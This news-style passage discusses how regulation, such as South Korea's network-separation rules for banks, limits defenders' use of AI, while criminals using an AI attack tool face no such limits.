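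Defenders also face limits on using AI that criminals can ignore. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. South Korea, for example, requires banks to separate parts of their networks, and regulators have been discussing since June whether to relax this requirement so that banks can use outside AI services to find weaknesses faster. A criminal who uses Artex to attack a bank needs no such permission. The criminal also loses little if the agent breaks something, while a bank that lets an agent change its own systems could lock out its customers.
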